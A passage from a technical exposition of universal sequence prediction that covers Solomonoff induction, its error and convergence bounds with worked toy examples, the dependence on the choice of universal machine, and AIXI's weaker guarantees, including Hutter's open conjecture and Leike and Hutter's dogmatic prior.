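n H + ((m − 1)/2) log₂ n

bits, where H is the entropy of the observed frequencies (the average number of bits per symbol that an ideal code needs). The second term pays for describing the frequencies. It makes every extra state cost something, so a map with more states is better only if it makes the data sufficiently more predictable.

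For a prediction task, one can apply this formula separately to the bits that follow each state. Here are the approximate results for 3,000 bits of the sequence with even runs:

| State | Code length in bits |
|---|---|
| The same for all histories | 2,761 |
| The last bit | 2,633 |
| Whether the current run of ones is odd or even | 2,010 |

Hutter's own criterion encodes the states and rewards instead of the observations, because an agent with a camera does not need to predict every pixel. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) applies the idea to maps based on context trees. It also describes a more general class of maps, in which the current state and the next observation determine the next state. The odd-even map belongs to this class.

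The states need not even form a Markov process. Hutter proved in 2014 that an agent can solve the original problem with a small set of states as long as the state determines, at least approximately, the best actions and their values. In the example with blocks of length 4 or 8, one can sort all histories into three groups by whether the next symbol is certainly 0, certainly 1, or equally likely to be either. The agent needs to know only the group to guess the next symbol, even though the group does not determine the probabilities of the next group.

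Hutter also showed that a limited number of states is enough for every environment. With discounting and bounded rewards, values lie in a fixed range, so one can group histories whose values for every action agree to within a small margin. The number of groups depends on the margin, the discount factor and the number of actions, but not on the environment. However, one has to know the values to form the groups, and Hutter says it is not obvious in advance whether his theorems help to design better algorithms. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) belongs to the same line of research.

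### Mixtures over programs

If the blocks of zeros and ones can have any length, a predictor with finitely many states will fail on some of them, because it cannot count high enough. But a short program can count the zeros and then predict the same number of ones. A Bayes mixture that includes this program as a hypothesis can learn that the program is right, even though no history recurs.

Suppose a mixture contains two hypotheses that assign the same probabilities to the lengths of the runs of zeros. Under the counting hypothesis, each run of ones is as long as the run of zeros before it. Under the random hypothesis, the run continues after every 1 with probability 1/2. After n zeros and the first 1, the counting hypothesis predicts the next n symbols with certainty, namely n − 1 ones and a 0. The random hypothesis gives those symbols a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so each block of n zeros followed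 by n ones multiplies the odds in favour of counting by 2ⁿ. Blocks with n = 4, 2 and 7 multiply the odds by 2¹³ = 8,192, even though no length has repeated. If the counting hypothesis had a weight of 1/1,000 before these blocks, it is now about eight times as likely as the random hypothesis.

The mixture stores what it has learned in the weights of hypotheses rather than in a table of states. Every symbol tests every hypothesis, whatever the history, so a mixture over programs need not assume that the sequence has limited memory, recurrence or stationarity. The block lengths could be 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on without end, never settling into a repeating pattern, and another short program would still predict the sequence perfectly. As long as the true distribution is among the hypotheses, the expected total squared error stays below a limit set by that distribution's starting weight.

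Computation is the main obstacle. In general, a mixture has to update each of its hypotheses after every symbol, and a list of all programs is infinite. Context tree weighting avoids updating each hypothesis separately only because its hypotheses share most of their parts.

### Why long dependence is harmless only in a passive environment

In a passive environment, an agent's guesses do not affect the sequence, so once it discovers the true distribution, it can do as well from then on as an agent that knew it from the start, however badly it guessed before. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, based a general theory of learning on this kind of recovery from past mistakes.

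They call an environment *value-stable* if an agent that has made any k moves, good or bad, can still catch up with an optimal agent, apart from a loss that becomes negligible compared with k. Observations and rewards may depend on the past in any way. They prove that for every countable list of value-stable environments (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …), a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in all of them. Sequence prediction easily meets the condition, because past mistakes cause no further loss once the agent knows the distribution.

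The proof is simple if the list contains only fixed sequences. The agent predicts each symbol using the first sequence on the list that agrees with everything it has seen. Each error eliminates a sequence, so if the true sequence is the fiftieth, the agent makes at most 49 errors, however far back the dependence in the sequence reaches. But the list must be countable. Ryabko and Hutter note that no policy can learn the class of all possible sequences, because for every policy there is a sequence on which it is wrong at every step.

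In an active environment, the past includes the agent's own actions, and the effects of an action may be permanent. Suppose an agent must first choose one of two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to no reward, and the agent cannot go back. If either door may be the good one, no policy does well in both cases.

Learning can fail even when every mistake is reversible. Ryabko and Hutter construct environments with two actions, a and b. In the basic environment, a always earns 1 and b always earns 0. In each of the others, a also earns 1, but b earns 2 once the agent has played a at least s times and has played b more times in a row than it has played a in total. Each of these environments has a different s.

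An agent that has played action a 1,000 times must play action b 1,001 times in a row to find out whether b will start to earn 2. In the basic environment, its average reward falls to about 1/2 by the end of this test, when it could have been 1. If the agent keeps testing, however rarely, its average will fall this low again and again, but if it eventually stops, it will miss the higher reward in every environment where s is large enough. So no policy achieves the best long-run average in all of these environments, even though the agent can recover from any k moves by losing about k in reward. Value-stability excludes them because this loss grows in proportion to k.

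Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, used a similar construction for discounted rewards. The action "up" always earns 1/2, while "down" earns 0 unless a long enough unbroken series of "down" unlocks a reward of 1. If an agent's value approaches the optimum in the environment where nothing can be unlocked, the agent must eventually stop trying such long series. It then falls short of the optimum by at least 1/4 in an environment where such a series would have unlocked the reward. They concluded that with any computable discounting, no agent's value converges to the optimum in every deterministic computable environment.

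A better predictor does not remove this limit. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proved that an agent maximising its expected reward under a Bayes mixture approaches the best average reward in every environment in the mixture, provided that a single policy can do so in all of them. No such policy exists for the environments with actions a and b. The agent may predict the results of the actions it takes almost perfectly and still never try the series of actions that would have yielded more reward.

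## An unknown computable sequence and Solomonoff's predictor

A Bayes mixture can learn a rule such as "as many ones as zeros" only if its list of hypotheses includes a program for that rule. Solomonoff's predictor has every program on its list and gives more weight to the shorter ones. The only assumption is that the sequence is computable, or more generally that some program can compute the probabilities that generate it. The predictor's total expected error is then finite, even if each symbol depends on symbols arbitrarily far back.

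### Random programs

The construction starts with a simple type of computer, the *monotone Turing machine*. It reads its input, which serves as its program, one bit at a time from left to right, and writes its output the same way, never changing a bit it has written. A machine U is *universal* if it can imitate every other machine T: for each T, there is a string of bits, the description of T, that when placed at the start of U's input makes U treat the rest exactly as T would.

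Now suppose that someone tosses a fair coin for every input bit of U. Solomonoff's distribution M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) take this sum over every program p such that U has read exactly p when it writes the last bit of x. Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Coin tosses produce a given 20-bit program with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A string therefore has a high probability if a short program prints it, or if a great many longer ones do.

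Some of these programs compute a fixed output, while others use their later input bits as random numbers. The simplest program of the second type copies its input to its output. If its description takes c bits, then M gives every string of n bits a probability of at least 2⁻ᶜ · 2⁻ⁿ, which is a fixed fraction of the string's probability under fair coin tosses. M therefore covers random sequences as well as fixed ones.

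Some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. They contribute to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). M is therefore not a probability distribution but a *semimeasure*, which is a function ν that gives the empty string at most 1 and satisfies ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x) for every x. A probability distribution is the special case in which both conditions hold with equality.

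### Weights that fall with complexity

The predictor can also be written as a Bayes mixture. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to describe them is to list them. The complexity K(ν) of a hypothesis ν is the length of the shortest program for its probabilities.

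Here no program may be the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where a program ends. A random input can then start with at most one of them, which means that the numbers 2^−ℓ(p) add up to at most 1. This makes 2^−K(ν) a possible weight for each hypothesis, and the mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν(x)

No program can list all computable probability distributions, the natural set of hypotheses, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish its calculations. Leonid Levin solved this problem by enlarging the set to all semimeasures that a computer can approximate from below. For each semimeasure ν, a program can produce estimates of ν(x) that never decrease and that converge to the true value. A program can list all of these semimeasures, and Hutter (2007) points out in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that the list then includes the mixture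 ξ itself.

M is on the list too. M and ξ each dominate everything on the list, so they dominate each other. They therefore agree up to a constant factor, meaning that neither gives any string more than a constant times the probability the other gives it. The *Solomonoff predictor* predicts the next symbol from either one, in the same way as any Bayes mixture. The error bounds below hold for both, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains, although the bounds for M contain an extra constant.

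### Six programs and a short string

A universal machine has infinitely many programs, but a toy machine with six shows how the predictor works. This machine prints nothing on any other input.

| Program | Length in bits | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 000000… | 16/64 |
| B | 2 | 111111… | 16/64 |
| C | 3 | 010101… | 8/64 |
| D | 4 | 01, then nothing | 4/64 |
| E | 5 | 011011… | 2/64 |
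| F | 6 | 01100110… | 1/64 |

Suppose the true sequence is the output of F, the longest program. The predictor always guesses the more probable bit.

| Bits seen | Their probability | Posterior weights | Next is 0 | Next is 1 | Guess | True bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | A 16/64, B 16/64, C 8/64, D 4/64, E 2/64, F 1/64 | 31/64 | 16/64 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 31/64 | A 16/31, C 8/31, D 4/31, E 2/31, F 1/31 | 16/31 | 15/31 | 0 | 1 |
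| 01 | 15/64 | C 8/15, D 4/15, E 2/15, F 1/15 | 8/15 | 3/15 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 3/64 | E 2/3, F 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0110 | 3/64 | E 2/3, F 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 01100 | 1/64 | F 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictor makes three errors, at the second, third and fifth bits. After the fifth bit only F remains, and every later guess is right. The third row shows the lost probability of a semimeasure, since the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to only 11/15. The other 4/15 belongs to program D, which has stopped.

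### Errors on a fixed sequence

The toy example also shows why the predictor can make only a limited number of errors. It guesses the more probable bit, so whenever it is wrong, the true bit had a probability of at most 1/2. Each error therefore at least halves the probability of the string seen so far. In the table, the errors reduce this probability from 31/64 to 15/64, from 15/64 to 3/64 and from 3/64 to 1/64. The probability can never fall below 1/64, because F predicts every bit correctly and keeps contributing its starting weight. Six halvings take a probability from 1 to 1/64, so there can be at most six errors.

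The same argument works for any mixture and any fixed sequence on its list. If the sequence has a starting weight of w, Hutter shows that the predictor makes at most log₂(1/w) errors. With the weight 2^−K(μ), this means that

number of errors ≤ K(μ)

For example, with equal weights on fifty sequences, the predictor makes at most 5 errors, because log₂ 50 is about 5.6. The agent in the previous section that followed the first listed sequence consistent with the data could make 49 errors.

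For some lists, no predictor can have a better guarantee. Suppose the list contains every string of k bits, each followed by zeros forever. There are 2ᵏ such sequences, so with equal weights the bound is k errors. Any predictor that guesses by a fixed rule will get all of the first k bits wrong on one of these sequences.

### The convergence theorem

If the sequence involves chance, the errors never end, even for an agent that knows μ. The predictor's probabilities nevertheless approach the true ones. For binary sequences, let y be the true probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, and let z be the predictor's probability for the same event. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 is that for every computable μ,

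Σ E[(z − y)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

The sum runs over infinitely many steps, and E is the average over sequences drawn from μ. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives a proof that needs only dominance and one inequality about probabilities.

The proof measures the predictor's error at each step by the *relative entropy*

d = y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z))

This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the next bit and the predictor's probability for it. It is zero if z = y and positive otherwise. The inequality is that

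2(z − y)² ≤ d

For example, if y = 0.5 and z = 0.4, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is about 0.0204. The inequality always holds. For fixed y, the derivative of d − 2(z − y)² with respect to z is (z − y) · (1/(z(1 − z)) − 4). The second factor is never negative, because z(1 − z) is at most 1/4. The difference is therefore 0 at z = y and never falls as z moves away from y in either direction. If the predictor is a semimeasure, its probability for a 0 may be less than 1 − z, but using this smaller number in the formula only makes d larger.

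The next step is to add up the relative entropies. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Over the first n steps, the expected relative entropies therefore add up to

Dₙ = E[ln(μ(x₁ … xₙ) / ξ(x₁ … xₙ))]

By dominance, ξ(x₁ … xₙ) is at least 2^−K(μ) · μ(x₁ … xₙ). The ratio inside the logarithm is thus at most 2^K(μ) for every string, so Dₙ is at most K(μ) · ln 2. By the inequality, the total expected squared error over the first n steps is then at most ½ · K(μ) · ln 2. This bound doesn't depend on n, so it also holds for the infinite sum.

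In the toy example, the squared errors are about 0.06, 0.27, 0.64, 0 and 0.44 for the first five bits and 0 afterwards. They add up to 1.41, below the bound of 2.08 for a six-bit program.

Since the infinite sum converges, z − y goes to zero with probability 1. The theorem also limits the expected number of large errors. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the total expected squared error is at most 34.7. Each error of more than 0.1 in the predicted probability adds more than 0.01 to the total squared error, so the expected number of such errors is less than 3,470. A similar theorem holds for larger alphabets.

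### Why a finite bound can cover an unbounded past

The proof does not limit how much of the past can affect the next symbol. Even if the probabilities μ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) depend on every earlier symbol, the logarithms still add up to the logarithm of a single ratio for the whole string. The bound depends on μ only through K(μ), the length of its program, which is finite for every computable μ because a program of fixed length can read a history of any length.

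Memory and complexity can be very different. In the binary digits of π, no fixed number of preceding digits determines the next one, because otherwise the digits would eventually repeat. But a short program computes them all, so the predictor makes few errors. A sequence that repeats a patternless block of a million bits requires a memory of at most a million symbols. Its complexity is also about a million bits, and the predictor may get about half of the first block wrong.

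Context tree weighting, the method from the previous section that averages over suffix trees, has a bound on its extra code length that grows with the logarithm of the number of symbols. The bound grows because the method has to estimate a probability for each context, and more precise estimates require more information. If the exact probabilities are computable, they are already on the Solomonoff predictor's list, and it only has to find them.

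Hutter illustrates the difference with a run of ones. Laplace's rule treats the sequence as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and after n ones it assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to a 0. The sum of these probabilities grows without limit, so however many ones have appeared, the rule assigns a probability of zero to ones continuing forever. Solomonoff's predictor gives a positive weight to the hypothesis that the sequence is all ones. The probabilities it assigns to a 0 therefore have a finite sum, and the probability it assigns to ones continuing forever approaches 1 as n grows.

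The bounds limit the total error but not when it occurs. After n ones, the predictor's probability that the next symbol is 0 is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. This is less than 1/n for most n but higher when n has a short description, as 2²⁰ does. A program that prints 2²⁰ ones and then a 0 is much shorter than one that switches at a typical number of similar size. Such high values must be rare, because the probabilities have a finite sum over all n.

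The remaining error can also be much smaller than K(μ) once the predictor has seen part of the sequence. Suppose each symbol is a picture, and the same picture appears at every step. If the picture takes a million bits to describe, the bound allows about a million errors. After the first picture, however, the rest of the sequence can be described very briefly as "the same again". Hutter proves that the expected future error after n symbols is at most about (K(μ | x₁ … xₙ) + K(n)) · ln 2, where K(μ | x₁ … xₙ) is the length of the shortest program for μ that may use the symbols seen so far. In this example, only a few errors can remain after one picture.

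If μ is not computable, K(μ) is undefined and the finite bound no longer applies, but the predictor can still do well. For example, Laplace's rule is computable and learns the bias of any coin, even a bias that no program can compute. M dominates Laplace's rule, so M's total relative entropy exceeds the rule's by at most a constant. The total grows roughly as half the logarithm of the number of tosses, and the average per toss goes to zero.

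Troiani and Murfet prove a result of this type for a large class of statistical models with several parameters. They construct a program that chooses the parameters at random and refines them step by step while it produces data. The difference between M's code length and that of the best parameters then grows no faster than λ log n. In well-behaved models, λ is half the number of parameters.

### From probabilities to rewards

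An agent that does not know μ can use the predictor's probabilities in its place and choose the action a that minimises the expected loss

Σₓ ξ(x | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · loss(a, x)

Suppose 0 stands for sunshine and 1 for rain, and the sequence so far is 01. The toy predictor gives sunshine probability 8/15 and rain 3/15. With the losses from the umbrella example, the umbrella's expected loss is 0.1 × 8/15 + 0.3 × 3/15, or about 0.11. The sunglasses' expected loss is 0.2, so the agent takes the umbrella. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1 would not change the choice.

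The greedy choice also has the highest expected total reward under the mixture ξ, so planning ahead would not change it. The backward argument for known probabilities works with ξ in place of μ because ξ gives future symbols the same probabilities whatever the agent guesses.

A predictor whose probabilities are nearly right can still guess the less probable bit, so convergence alone does not determine how much reward the agent loses by using ξ. If each wrong guess loses 1 unit of reward, guessing the less probable bit reduces the expected reward by at most twice the error in the probability. The total loss is largest when small errors are spread evenly over many steps. If the squared errors sum to C over n steps, each error is then √(C/n), and the total loss can reach 2√(Cn). With the theorem's value for C, this is √(2n · K(μ) ln 2).

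Neri Merhav and Meir Feder proved a bound of this form for general losses, as *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* recounts. Hutter's bound is usually better because it replaces the number of steps with the loss that even the informed agent must expect. Let L(μ) be the total expected loss over n steps of an agent that knows μ, and L(ξ) that of an agent that uses the mixture. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then

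L(ξ) − L(μ) ≤ D + √(4 · L(μ) · D + D²), where D = K(μ) · ln 2

For example, suppose K(μ) is 100 bits and the informed agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

| Guesses | Errors of the informed agent | Extra errors at most, by Hutter's bound | Extra errors at most, by Merhav and Feder's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 250 | 372 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,177 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,736 | 3,723 |
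| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 5,335 | 11,774 |

The limit on extra errors grows only with the square root of the number of guesses, and the limit per guess falls from 0.25 after a thousand guesses to about 0.005 after a million. On a fixed sequence, L(μ) is zero and Hutter's bound is 2D, or about 139 errors here. The halving argument gives a lower limit of 100. Merhav and Feder's bound would grow without end even in this case.

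In the prediction task, the reward is 1 minus the loss, so the extra loss equals the reward that the agent gives up by not knowing μ. On a fixed sequence, the agent loses at most K(μ) points over its lifetime, so its average reward approaches 1. When the sequence involves chance, its average reward approaches that of an agent that knows μ.

Hutter (2000) applies the bound to a betting game in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with two black and four white. In each round, the dealer picks a die by some fixed rule, and the player stakes $3 on a colour and gets back $5 if it comes up. A player who knows the rule wins two thirds of the bets and gains 33 cents a round on average. A player who uses the Solomonoff predictor has a positive expected profit after at most 330 · ln 2 · K(μ) rounds, plus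 a constant. If the complexity of μ is 20 bits, the first term is about 4,600 rounds.

These results assume a passive environment. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) considers this assumption the main theoretical limitation of Solomonoff's method. The known bound on this task is weaker for AIXI, which must also allow for environments that respond to its guesses.

### The choice of machine

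K, M and ξ all depend on the universal machine U. The *invariance theorem* limits the difference that the choice can make. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x

U can run any program for V after reading a description of V, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of that description. The same holds with the machines exchanged, and c is the length of the longer description. Similarly, the probabilities that the two machines give to any string differ by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. As *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes, theorists usually treat the choice of machine as unimportant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

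In prediction, changing the machine adds at most about c to the limit on errors for a fixed sequence. If c is 1,000 bits, this matters little over a million guesses, but the choice of machine can determine all of the first ten.

For instance, one can build a machine V that prints 0101010101 followed by ones forever if its first input bit is 0, and runs U on the rest of the input if that bit is 1. V is universal because it can do whatever U can. Suppose the distribution M for U gives the string 0101010101 a probability of 0.01. For V, the string has a probability of 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.01 = 0.505, of which at least 1/2 belongs to outputs that continue with a 1. After the ten alternating bits, the predictor for V therefore assigns a probability of at least 0.99 to the next bit being 1, while most people would expect a 0.

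This strange prediction does little damage. Every program for U also works on V with one extra bit in front, so the limit on errors for the alternating sequence rises by only one. The same trick can make a predictor almost certain of any continuation of any short string while hardly changing its guarantee for long sequences.

The constant c can be as large as one likes. If V prints a patternless million-bit string when its first input bit is 0, that string has a one-bit program on V but needs about a million bits on U. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that it matters whether one chooses the machines before or after the sequence. The difference in complexity per symbol between two fixed machines disappears as the sequence grows, but once a sequence is given, one can choose two machines whose complexities for it differ by any amount.

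Even without unusual machines, how one describes the possibilities affects their starting probabilities. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a closed box that contains a carrot, an apple or an orange. If the first bit of the code distinguishes vegetables from fruit and a second bit distinguishes the two fruits, random bits give the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. If the code instead has one letter for each object, each has a probability of 1/3.

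Hutter replies to the objection about short sequences that natural universal machines can simulate each other with descriptions of reasonable size, and that people rarely have to predict a short sequence without other knowledge. They can put what they already know, such as a record of earlier scientific observations, in front of the new data. The combined string is long, so the prediction depends less on the choice of machine. This helps only if the background data are long compared with c. Sterkenburg objects that the error bounds hold for every universal machine and so provide no reason to prefer a "natural" one.

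Averaging over universal machines still leaves a choice, because one must choose their weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) assigns these weights with a second prior. If that prior includes all universal machines, the possible predictors are the same as those one can get by choosing a single machine.

Hutter and Sterkenburg also disagree about how much the preference for short programs contributes. Hutter argues that the weights 2^−K(ν) are essentially the best possible, because any other weights that a short program can compute improve the error bounds by at most a constant, for every μ. He concludes that the theory supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Sterkenburg replies that the proof of convergence uses only dominance, which any set of positive weights provides. The two points are compatible. Any positive weights give a finite error bound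 for each hypothesis, but the weights cannot all be large because they must add up to at most 1. Simplicity, as measured by the chosen machine, determines which sequences the predictor learns quickly.

### Approximation from below

No program can compute the Solomonoff predictor. Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, and no general method can determine this. One can only approximate M(x) from below. A computer can run all programs side by side, giving each a little more time in turn, and add 2^−ℓ(p) to a running total whenever a program p prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but one can never tell how far it still has to rise, because a program that has run for a billion steps without printing x may still print it.

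The predictions are harder to approximate than M itself, because each one is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall as the computation continues. Suppose, for some string x, the computer has so far found a 20-bit program that continues it with a 1 and a 22-bit program that continues it with a 0. After rescaling, the estimated probability of a 1 is 80 per cent. If a slow 15-bit program later turns out to continue x with a 0, the estimate falls to 3 per cent. The estimates eventually settle down, but nobody can tell when they have. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no procedure can approximate the predictions from below, although one can approximate M this way.

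Hutter regards the predictor as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg doubts that this standard provides much guidance. Anyone who has to make a prediction must stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which must fail on some computable sequence.

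## The same sequence given to the universal agent AIXI

The Solomonoff predictor makes at most K(z) errors on a computable sequence z, but it can only predict. AIXI uses the same kind of mixture to choose actions in any environment, including ones that respond to its actions. In a prediction task, it therefore has to learn that its guesses do not affect the sequence, and the known guarantees for them are much weaker.

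AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take actions as input. At each step, a program q reads the agent's action and then prints an observation and a reward, which together form a *percept* e. The mixture gives a series of percepts the probability

ξ(e₁ … eₙ | a₁ … aₙ) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q)

The sum runs over all programs q that print e₁ … eₙ when they read the actions a₁ … aₙ. A program for a prediction task prints the same symbols whatever the actions are, and uses the actions only to compute the rewards. Other programs in the sum model games, mazes or bandits.

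AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward under this mixture. After a history h, the value is

Vₜ(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [r(e) + Vₜ₊₁(h a e)]

where r(e) is the reward in the percept e. This is the recursion for an agent that knows μ, with ξ in place of μ and with probabilities that may depend on the action. Hutter considers the horizon the only important parameter left open by this definition. He expected the choice of universal machine to matter only slightly.

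### Why AIXI does not become the predictor

Hutter's proof that an agent that knows μ should make the greedy choice relies on a symmetry. Earning 1 for a guess of 1 is exactly as likely as earning 0 for a guess of 0, because both mean that the bit was 1. AIXI's mixture lacks the symmetry because it also contains environments that do not reward the agent for predicting a bit. At any single step, a deterministic environment can treat the two guesses in four ways:

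| What the environment does at this step | Reward for guessing 0 | Reward for guessing 1 | Weight in an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards a guess of 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rewards a guess of 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Rewards either guess | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Rewards neither guess | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

With these weights, earning 1 after guessing 1 has probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, but earning 0 after guessing 0 has probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. A predictor of bits uses only the first two rows, so its two probabilities are always equal.

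The last two rows also change what AIXI learns from a reward. If it guesses 0 and earns nothing, it cannot be sure that a guess of 1 would have earned a point. Seeing the true symbol does not remove this uncertainty, because the mixture contains environments in which the symbol depends on the guess. The value of later steps can therefore depend on the present guess, so the backward argument for the greedy choice no longer works.

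### An exponential bound for a horizon of one

Hutter proved an error bound for the simplest case, in which the sequence z is fixed and computable and AIXI has a horizon of one. AIXI then chooses whichever guess is more likely to earn a reward at the present step. He showed that

number of errors ≤ 2^(K(z) + c)

where the constant c depends on the universal machine but not on z.

The proof tracks the total weight of the programs that are consistent with everything so far, which is at most 1 at the start. Suppose AIXI guesses 0 at some step and the true bit is 1. Let A be the weight of the remaining programs that predicted a reward for guessing 0, and B the weight of those that predicted a reward for guessing 1. AIXI guessed 0, so A is at least as large as B. B includes the weight of the true environment, which has a program that consists of the shortest program for z and a short instruction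 to compare each guess with the next bit. B is therefore at least 2^−(K(z) + c). The guess earns no reward, which rules out every program counted in A. Each error thus removes a weight of at least 2^−(K(z) + c), so AIXI makes at most 2^(K(z) + c) errors.

Each error by the Solomonoff predictor at least halves the total weight of the remaining programs, because every one that goes on printing predicts either a 0 or a 1. For AIXI, most of the weight may belong to programs that reward neither guess. An error doesn't rule these out, and may rule out only a single program about as long as the true one.

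| K(z) in bits | Most errors by the Solomonoff predictor | Most errors by AIXI with a horizon of one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

The table leaves out the constant c. Including it would make the comparison worse for AIXI, because ten more bits of program add 10 errors to the predictor's limit but multiply AIXI's limit by 1,024.

A small mixture shows how an agent can come close to such a bound. Suppose the true sequence is 0000… and has a weight of 1 per cent. The other 99 per cent is split equally among 90 hypotheses, which have 1.1 per cent each. Under hypothesis i, neither guess earns anything before step i, and from then on only a guess of 1 earns a point. At step 1, only the true hypothesis predicts a reward for guessing 0, and only hypothesis 1 predicts one for guessing 1. Hypothesis 1 has slightly more weight, so a greedy agent guesses 1 and is wrong.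 The error refutes only hypothesis 1, so at step 2 the agent makes the same mistake because of hypothesis 2. It makes 90 errors in a row. If all the hypotheses had been fixed sequences, a weight of 1 per cent on the true one would have limited the errors to six.

AIXI's weights are less misleading. A sequence of zeros has a very short program, while a program for hypothesis i must specify the number i. The misleading program is therefore longer than the true one, and has less weight, at all but a limited number of steps.

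### Hutter's conjecture

Hutter did not think his bound was the best possible. He had "the strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that AIXI's errors grow only in proportion to K(z), as the predictor's do. One argument was that AIXI's rule for choosing a guess looks formally like the predictor's. The other was that he could not construct a sequence on which AIXI makes more errors than that. He added that AIXI would not be good enough for realistic applications if the exponential bound were sharp.

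With many symbols, the agent can actually make exponentially many errors. In Hutter's "OnlyOne" example, a single action out of many is always right, and the agent learns only whether it chose correctly. With 1,024 actions, any fixed order of trying them can lead to 1,023 errors. Specifying the right action takes about ten bits, so the number of errors is about 2^K. Hutter uses the example to show how hard the general problem is, but it is also a prediction task in which the sequence repeats one symbol and the agent sees only its reward. A bound proportional to K(z) is therefore possible only if the alphabet is small or the agent sees the symbols.

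The conjecture was still open when Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, asked whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff's scheme, and called this an important question for universal artificial intelligence. He also described a possible way to improve the bound. After a long history, a short program with access to that history can often describe the rest of the environment. If AIXI's weights at that point matched the lengths of these shorter programs, the exponent would shrink from K(z) to something close to zero, and even an exponential bound would be small. The weights do not match these lengths in general, but Hutter suggested that they might if one grouped hypotheses that are essentially the same.

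Hutter had proved his bound only for a horizon of one, which is enough for prediction but useless for chess. An agent meant for every task needs a single rule for its horizon. Hutter left the analysis of longer horizons for future work, and they turn out to make the problem worse.

### Learning only about the actions taken

The proof that the Solomonoff predictor's probabilities converge also works for AIXI's mixture, with the actions as given information. AIXI therefore learns to predict the percepts that follow the actions it takes (*on-policy* learning), but it is not guaranteed to learn what would have followed other actions (*counterfactual* learning). To make the same choices as an agent that knows μ, AIXI needs accurate probabilities for the actions it rejects as well as for the one it takes, a difficulty Hutter already saw in 2000.

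In some environments, an agent cannot find out which action is better without risking a permanent loss of reward. In Hutter's *heaven-and-hell* example, the agent chooses between two doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to none. Because of cases like this, no agent can come close to the best possible reward in all environments.

Hutter calls an environment *pseudo-passive* if AIXI's total reward over m steps falls short of the best possible by an amount that becomes negligible compared with m. He expected passive environments to be pseudo-passive, because a wrong guess in a prediction task loses one point and doesn't reduce the reward available later. In the heaven and hell example, the shortfall can be all m points.

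But AIXI does not know at the start that an environment is passive. If its prior gives enough weight to the possibility that a particular guess leads to hell, it will never make that guess, and so will never discover that the guess is harmless.

### The dogmatic prior

A *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow any computable policy π that its designer chooses. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct it from an ordinary universal mixture ξ. They first define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever. The new mixture is

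ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small positive number. It is still universal, because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight.

Leike and Hutter scale values so that 1 means the highest reward at every future step and 0 means no future reward. They prove that AIXI with the mixture ξ′ keeps following π as long as π's value under ξ stays above ε.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probabilities to everything it observes, so experience doesn't change their relative weights, which stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. If the agent departs from π, its expected value is 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. The weighted average is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth more than ε under both, so AIXI follows π. It would depart only if following π were worth less than ε.

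### Always guessing 0

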